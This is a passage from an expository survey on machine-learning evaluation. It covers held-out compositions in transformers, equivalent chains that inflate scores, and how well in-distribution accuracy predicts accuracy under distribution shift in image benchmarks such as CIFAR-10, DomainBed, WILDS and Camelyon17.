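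Results on the easiest pair are good evidence that the model had learned something about the separate operators. The researchers took 200 examples of XOR then OR and changed the numbers that identify one operator to fit a different one. The model named the new operator 77–100% of the time and nearly always gave the same answer as before for the other operator. In one model, disabling one attention head cut accuracy on the missing pair from 69% to 47%, but cut accuracy on seen chains by only 1.7 points.

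### Trained chains learned, new ones at zero

The operator models nearly always got some of the missing pair right. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting where small transformers got none right. The models received a string of six letters and a list of functions to apply in order. Each of the six functions replaced every letter with another according to its own random one-to-one table.

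Six functions make 30 ordered pairs if none is used twice, and 24 of those pairs went into training. The researchers compared direct models, which learn only from the final string, with step-by-step models, which also learn to write the string after each function. The direct models had a dev accuracy of 90–100% on new strings for the pairs they had trained on, but scored 0% on the six held-out pairs. The result was the same for longer chains, up to all six functions, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

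One could suspect that final strings alone don't reveal what a new pair does. For one-to-one functions, they do. Suppose "A then D" is missing, but "A then C", "B then C" and "B then D" are all in training. To find out what A then D does to a letter x:

1. Look up what A then C does to x.
2. Find the letter z that B then C turns into the same result. Since C never gives two letters the same result, B must turn z into the same letter that A makes of x.
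3. Look up what B then D does to z. A then D does the same to x.

The direct models didn't learn this method or an equivalent one. It would fail if C mapped two letters to the same letter, because step 2 could then pick the wrong z. The operator researchers mean this kind of gap when they blame right shift.

The zero also depends on exact-match scoring of all six letters, so it rules out a working procedure but not partial knowledge of one. Random guessing among sequences of six different letters would succeed about once in 166 million tries. Even a model that got each letter right half the time, independently, would score only 1.6%.

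### Composition equivalence

Pruthi and colleagues built a second dataset from six functions with more structure, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, and returning the most frequent letter. The same direct models now did well on many held-out chains, especially those of four to six functions, and so appeared to generalise.

The difference came largely from equivalent chains. Pruthi and colleagues call two chains equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. For "banana", keeping the vowels, then finding the most frequent letter, then sorting gives "a". Finding the most frequent letter, then sorting, then keeping the vowels also gives "a". The two chains agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel. If the first is in the training set and the second is in the test set, a model can answer correctly by treating the new list of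 functions as if it were the old one.

To measure this, they ran every pair of compositions on 1,000 random inputs and linked those whose outputs matched at least 1% of the time. Linked compositions formed a class. They then varied the share of test compositions that had a member of their class in training:

| Test compositions with an equivalent in training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
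| Accuracy on the test compositions | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

These chains had six functions each. Accuracy rises with every step, but not in proportion, because one equivalent chain is often not enough. This is clearer with the letter-replacing functions. Pruthi and colleagues added an identity function, which leaves the string unchanged, in any of the seven positions among the other six. That gives 720 classes, each with seven exactly equivalent chains. The direct models had to be trained on at least four or five members of a class before they got the others right, whereas a model that had learned that the identity function does nothing would have needed only one.

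The dataset with sorting and vowels gives less clear evidence about what lowers the score. Its 720 chains of six functions fell into only 14 classes, and the two classes that Pruthi and colleagues describe differ in which functions come last. Keeping classes apart therefore also changes which functions end the chains the models are given, and this could lower the score by itself.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) applies a related idea to new inputs for one fixed task, rather than to new chains of functions. If two fragments of an input always lead to the same result in the same context, a learner can swap one for the other. A pattern-matching learner is dependable only on inputs it can reach from the training examples by such swaps.

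Equivalence may also explain some older results. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) reported that a transformer trained on very few compositions could generalise to exponentially many, and did so better when it wrote out intermediate results. Pruthi and colleagues accept that writing out intermediate results helps, but think the limited success of the models that answered directly came from how the test was set up. The averages probably included compositions from training, and identity functions used as padding created equivalents. Including training compositions can by itself raise the average a lot. A model that gets 100% on the 80% of compositions it was trained on and 0% on the rest averages 80%.

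The effect also appears in a larger model. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a pre-trained language model, to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They picked nine problems with six programs for each. When training included four of a problem's programs, accuracy on the other two usually improved, often by a lot, but it improved only slightly when training included none. Replacing the functions' names with random strings didn't change the pattern, so the model wasn't just recognising names. But real programs also differ in length, structure and the libraries they use, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence explains the whole gap.

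Step-by-step models can also use equivalent chains of functions. On the dataset with sorting and vowels, they sometimes gave the right final string after wrong intermediate ones. With the letter-replacing functions, where no two chains were equivalent, final accuracy and accuracy on the whole derivation were identical. Scoring the intermediate steps is therefore an easy way to detect this shortcut.

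In the operator experiment, equivalence lowers the score rather than raising it. The model has to name the two operators, so if a pair seen in training fits the same numbers as the held-out pair, the model can name the seen pair and be marked wrong.

### Module coverage

A held-out composition can also be hard because its parts turn up in unfamiliar places. Pruthi and colleagues call a function in a chain a module, and module coverage is the extent to which each module occurs in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, in training as in the test. They measure the shift in positions by

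D = (1/k) × Σⱼ Σᵢ qⱼ(i) ln(qⱼ(i)/pⱼ(i)),

where k is the length of the chain, and pⱼ(i) and qⱼ(i) are the shares of training and test chains with module i in position j. If the shares are equal everywhere, D is zero. Suppose that A comes first in 90% of training chains and B in 10%, and that the test reverses this. The first position then contributes 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76, to the sum over positions. A similar measure compares pairs of neighbouring modules.

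As D grew, accuracy fell on both datasets for both direct and step-by-step models. It fell faster where training contained equivalents, which Pruthi and colleagues attribute to shortcuts that depend on familiar positions. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) found something closer to a threshold in a related task, where accuracy on new combinations dropped sharply once training coverage was too low.

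A large D doesn't always mean that the model had too little practice with a module in a given position, because D also depends on which modules the test set emphasises. In the operator experiment, every operator filled each position in one seventh of the training chains. A test set that contains only XOR then OR still has D = ln 7, or about 1.95, because XOR is always first there and OR always second.

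### Reading a low or a high score

A researcher can separate some of the possible explanations for a low held-out score. If a search given the structure of the task can't find the answer from the training data, the data don't determine the rule, so the low score isn't evidence of a fault in the model. If the search succeeds, as it did with the operators, the model has learned something other than the rule. It may have learned a shortcut, in which case its wrong answers will follow a pattern, like the left shapes that Ootani's models gave. Or it may have learned a rough version of the right rule, in which case its errors will be more scattered.

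A model can score well on a held-out composition by substituting a trained one that often gives the same output. If the two compositions agree on 60% of inputs, a model that makes this substitution will score 60%. The best score that any such substitution could achieve is therefore a more informative baseline than chance, and only accuracy above it suggests that the model has combined the parts in a new way. Looking inside the model can also help. Exoo and colleagues found that their transformer used the same component for addition whether a number was given directly or through a variable, as one would expect from a reusable procedure.

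The check for equivalents must also count partial matches. Pruthi and colleagues repeated their comparison with stricter definitions of equivalence:

| Outputs must match on at least | Accuracy with "no" equivalents in training | Accuracy with equivalents for every test composition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

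A researcher using the 95% threshold would conclude that models get 84% of genuinely new compositions right. Most of that success comes from trained compositions that match the new ones on many inputs, but on fewer than 95% of them. The scores in the first row differ somewhat from the 0.4% and 78.2% reported above for the same threshold, but the gap between the rows is far larger than that difference.

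### What to report with a split

A researcher who had removed only one operator pair could have reported a held-out score anywhere from 9% to 73%, depending on the pair, with nearly the same accuracy on seen chains. A sound split therefore removes several compositions, and each should be scored separately because an average hides which ones failed. The results should also include how many compositions were missing at once. The operator models had 48 of 49 pairs to learn from, while the direct models had 24 of 30, so their tests weren't equally difficult.

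Each score should appear with the chance level, a similarity-based baseline and the result of the check for equivalents. In the operator experiment, chance was about 2% and the similarity baseline ranged from 0% to 18.2%, depending on the pair. Without those figures, a reader might mistake the 12.3% score on OR then AND for guessing, although the baseline for that pair was 0.4%.

If the researcher uses held-out compositions to decide when to stop training, as with a generalisation validation set on COGS, the final score should come from a different set of held-out compositions.

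Scores should also be reported for each run, because runs on the same pair can differ widely. The mean for NAND then OR is 54.4%, close to the 55.3% for AND then left shift, but its three runs scored 37.0%, 47.6% and 78.6%. The highest of these beat every run on XOR then OR, the pair with the highest mean.

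## Natural datasets where in-distribution accuracy does predict

The operator models' accuracy on trained chains gave no hint of how well they would do on a missing pair. Image classifiers are often more predictable. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods, which label an image by the training images most like it, to the neural networks of the time. They compared each model's accuracy on new images from its training source with its accuracy on images from a different source, its shifted accuracy. On many pairs of datasets, the models lay close to a single line:

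| Training source | Shifted images | Models | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set made in the same way | 1,060 | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another collection | 949 | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set made in the same way | 219 | 99.6% |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Later images, scored on the worst region | 162 | 98.4% |
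| Wildlife photos, pre-trained models | Photos from new cameras | 66 | 88.1% |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from new cameras | 63 | 53.6% |

Even where the fit was close, models usually did worse on the shifted images than in distribution, but the models that did best in distribution also did best on the shifted images. On CIFAR-10.2, the line stayed the same when Miller and colleagues changed the models' size, trained them on between 1% and 80% of the data, or tested them after every epoch. Stopping at the best dev score should therefore do little harm there, unlike early stopping on COGS.

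The relationship was less regular for the wildlife photos. Models pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so two models with equal in-distribution accuracy could differ in accuracy on photos from new cameras.

### The probit scale

The trends are closest to straight lines when Miller and colleagues plot both accuracies on a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. Accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% have probits of 0, 1 and 2.

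They use a simple model to explain why this scale might work. Suppose the images of two classes scatter around two centres, with the same spread σ in every direction, and a linear classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between the centres. If each centre is a distance m from the boundary, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the area under the normal curve up to that point. The probit of its accuracy is therefore m/σ. Now suppose that, on the shifted images, the centres are α times as far from the midpoint and the spread is γ times as large. The probit becomes

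αm/(γσ) = (α/γ) × (m/σ).

Every such classifier's probit changes by the same factor, so all the classifiers lie on a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, for example:

| In-distribution accuracy | Probit | Probit after the shift | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 1 | 0.7 | 75.8% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 1.4 | 91.9% |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 2.16 | 98.5% |

Miller and colleagues also let the centres move in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the one a given classifier uses, so the move adds only a little scatter around the line. The result holds only if the direction of the shift is independent of the classifiers.

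The probit scale stretches the region near 100%. The gap between 99.6% and 99.9% is about 35 times as long on it as a gap of 0.3 points at 84%. But the uncertainty stretches too. For the two name-city runs, with four errors and one error in 1,000, the 95% confidence intervals are:

| Errors | Interval for accuracy | Interval for the probit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.0% to 99.9% | 2.32 to 3.06 |
| 1 | 99.4% to nearly 100% | 2.54 to 4.05 |

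The intervals overlap on both scales because the transformation preserves order. On either scale, the difference between the runs is about 1.3 times its standard error. A run with no errors has an infinite probit, though its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 99.6%, so the probit scale can't separate COGS models that all score 100%.

### Choosing a model by its in-distribution score

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested how well in-distribution accuracy works for choosing a model. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. They hid one domain at a time and trained on the others, using nine training algorithms. For each algorithm they tried 20 random settings and chose among them in three ways:

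- In-distribution validation uses new images from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one of the training domains, tests on it, and averages the results over all such choices.
- Oracle validation uses images from the hidden domain, which a researcher normally wouldn't have.

These are the accuracies on the hidden domains for ordinary training, which simply minimises the average error on the training images:

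| Dataset | In-distribution | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| Average | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

On average, in-distribution validation came within two points of the oracle and beat leave-one-domain-out validation by 3.2 points. For all nine algorithms, the oracle ranked first, in-distribution validation second and leave-one-domain-out validation third. But most of the 3.2-point lead comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, the oracle averages 70.7%, in-distribution validation 69.5% and leave-one-domain-out validation 68.7%, so the lead shrinks to 0.8 points.

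In Colored MNIST, the relation between a handwritten digit's colour and its label changes between domains. In-distribution validation beat leave-one-domain-out validation on this dataset, but it was still a poor guide. IRM, an algorithm that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every domain, scored 51.8% with in-distribution validation and 70.2% with the oracle. At least one of the 20 settings did much better on the hidden domains than the one selected using in-distribution accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that their results don't make in-distribution validation the right method.

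A later collection, WILDS, has ten datasets from real applications. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that WILDS showed large drops in accuracy persist on natural shifts, even for methods that do very well on synthetic ones. The satellite images and wildlife photos that Miller and colleagues used come from WILDS, and so does Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in images of tissue. Its shifted images come from a hospital that contributed no training images, and differ from the training images mainly in how the laboratory stained and photographed the tissue.

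On Camelyon17, the linear trend disappears. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, Miller and colleagues found accuracies on the shifted data from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The variation remained when they averaged ten runs of each model. Strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced the variation but didn't remove it. In-distribution accuracy can therefore be a good way to choose a model for one WILDS dataset and a poor way for another.

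### New combinations in pictures

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) tested models on held-out combinations of attributes in more than 5,000 training runs. The models had to name several attributes of an object in a picture, such as its size, shape and colour, and an answer counted only if every attribute was correct. Nearly every model had perfect in-distribution accuracy, but most did much worse on the new combinations.

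Camposampiero and colleagues also varied how far the new combinations were from the training data. Suppose small blue cubes are missing from training. In the easier test, the training data still contains objects that share two of the three attributes, such as small blue balls. In the harder test, the training data also lacks whole pairs of attributes, so the closest training object may share only one. On two of the six datasets, most models got about 100% on the easier test and struggled on the harder one, even though the amount of training data was the same.

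They chose among models by accuracy on a random tenth of the training data. They also tried selection measures designed for new combinations, but these did no better. This only weakly supports in-distribution validation, because in-distribution accuracy can hardly rank models when nearly all of them score perfectly on it. The other measures may therefore have been uninformative too.

On the I-RAVEN dataset, an ordinary 18-layer network got 11.3% of the new combinations right, while a version with a separate network for each attribute got 76.1%. The second version has several times as many parameters, and a researcher who looked only at near-perfect dev scores would have had no reason to use it.

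### Better in distribution, worse elsewhere

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower accuracy under distribution shift. On Camelyon17, they took ten networks trained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, the classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on images from a new hospital.

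The in-distribution scores covered only a narrow range, which made the decline in shifted accuracy hard to see. Teney and colleagues then trained another 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Their scores covered a wider range, and the decline became obvious. For some networks, shifted accuracy first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

They also tested five other datasets without this penalty and found an inverse relationship between in-distribution and shifted accuracy, to varying degrees, in four of them. The inverse relationship was clear on abstracts of scientific papers from a later period and on pictures of birds that reversed the usual link between bird and background. On yearbook portraits, the two accuracies mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the best models. On hospital records, the fifth dataset, the relationship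 was mostly positive.

Earlier studies could miss such trade-offs because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only the Camelyon17 classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the decline disappeared, leaving a vertical band of classifiers with similar in-distribution accuracy and very different shifted accuracy. They also criticise studies that keep only the models with the best in-distribution scores and then report no trade-off, since this selection discards the models that might have revealed one. DomainBed partly avoids this problem because it includes an oracle, but the oracle covers only the final state of each model, so it can't reveal a better model from earlier in training.

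Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong training labels and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can also be enough together to make the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy negative. They proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error after the shift under these conditions. Shortcuts can contribute by overshadowing the more complex features the task requires, which leaves a large set of features that don't help after the shift.

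Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, study other predictors, such as how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They find that a measure that predicts the drop in accuracy from training images to clean test images doesn't reliably predict the drop from training images to corrupted ones. This is consistent with the line for foggy images, because these measures predict the drop in accuracy rather than accuracy itself. A model that falls from 70% to 65% has a smaller drop than one that falls from 99% to 85%, but it is less accurate on corrupted images.

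### How one shortcut can produce both patterns

A simple calculation shows how a shortcut can lead to either a rising or a falling line. Suppose a model classifies birds by background in a share s of pictures and by shape in the rest. Shape gives it the right answer with probability p, before and after the shift. Background gives the right answer with probability q in distribution and q′ after the shift. If the choice between the two doesn't depend on the picture, then

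in-distribution accuracy = p + s(q − p)

shifted accuracy = p + s(q′ − p).

Let p be 90% and q be 95%, so that using the background raises the dev score. The effect on shifted accuracy depends on q′:

| Share classified by background | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy if q′ = 93% | Shifted accuracy if q′ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 91.5% | 70% |
| 1 | 95% | 93% | 50% |

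The models that use the background most are the best on both the in-distribution and shifted test sets, as long as the background remains more reliable than shape after the shift. If it becomes less reliable than shape, the ranking reverses on the shifted set.

Models can also differ in how well they recognise shapes. Suppose they all use the background in half the pictures, but p ranges from 60% to 90%. In-distribution accuracy then rises from 77.5% to 92.5%, and shifted accuracy rises by the same 15 points, from 55% to 70%, even if q′ is only 50%. Across a broad collection of good and bad models, shifted accuracy can therefore rise with in-distribution accuracy even though all the models rely on a shortcut that fails. Among the best models, which all recognise shapes about equally well, differences in how much they use the background may matter more, and shifted accuracy can fall as in-distribution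 accuracy rises.

### When the line should hold

The contrast between Miller and colleagues' image classifiers and the transformers with saturated dev scores may depend on how much the models' in-distribution accuracies vary, whether the features they use still help after the shift, and whether the evaluation removes the shortcut.

Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet networks differed only in their seed, unlike the 219 varied ImageNet models behind the 99.6% fit, and their validation accuracy explained less than 1% of the variance on shifted images. Restricted range alone could produce this contrast. If a line explains 99% of the variance in a broad collection, it would explain only about 1% in a collection with a hundredth of the spread in in-distribution accuracy and the same scatter around the line. But Jordan also used different shifted images, including sketches, and neither study tested this explanation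 by narrowing a single collection step by step. Teney and colleagues came closer to such a test by showing that leaving out most training lengths hid the pattern on Camelyon17. A wide spread isn't enough to produce a precise line, though, because Miller and colleagues found none on Camelyon17 at any level of in-distribution accuracy.

Miller and colleagues tested more directly whether the kind of shift matters by adding two kinds of noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. Noise of equal strength in every direction gave an R² of only 0.44, while noise that varied in the same directions as the images gave 0.93. According to their theory, equal noise does the most damage to features that normally vary little from image to image, so models that depend on those features lose more accuracy than others with the same in-distribution score, whereas noise that matches the images affects all features in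 proportion to how much they normally vary.

The reversed bird backgrounds are a clearer case of a feature that becomes misleading. Teney and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that adding such a feature can lower the in-distribution loss while raising the shifted loss. They propose that the relationship between in-distribution and shifted performance tends to weaken and then reverse as shifts get larger, but call this ordering informal. For Camelyon17, the best in-distribution models may rely on features specific to the training hospitals, but this is still an inference. Miller and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that many images from the same slide or hospital are very similar. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, they found that shifted accuracy varied more when the test set contained many near-copies.

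None of these studies kept a set of natural-image models fixed while gradually reducing how much of the evaluation set the shortcut covers. Camposampiero and colleagues made their tests harder by making the new combinations less similar to those in training, but they also retrained the models each time. The claim that removing the shortcut breaks the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is therefore an inference from the earlier cases, such as the BERT runs' widely varying scores on swapped sentences.

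CIFAR-10.2, by contrast, was collected with a procedure close to the one used for CIFAR-10, so a background that went with a certain class in CIFAR-10 probably still does. A model that relies on the background could then do well on both sets and fall on the line. Miller and colleagues didn't measure shortcut coverage, and their fit shows that in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy on the new images but doesn't show that the models use the intended features.

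Their theory also requires that the direction of the shift not depend on the models. They note that an adversary who knows the models can choose a direction that destroys the linear relationship. Someone who builds a held-out composition set to expose a suspected shortcut is similar to this adversary, because they choose inputs on which a model that uses the shortcut will fail.
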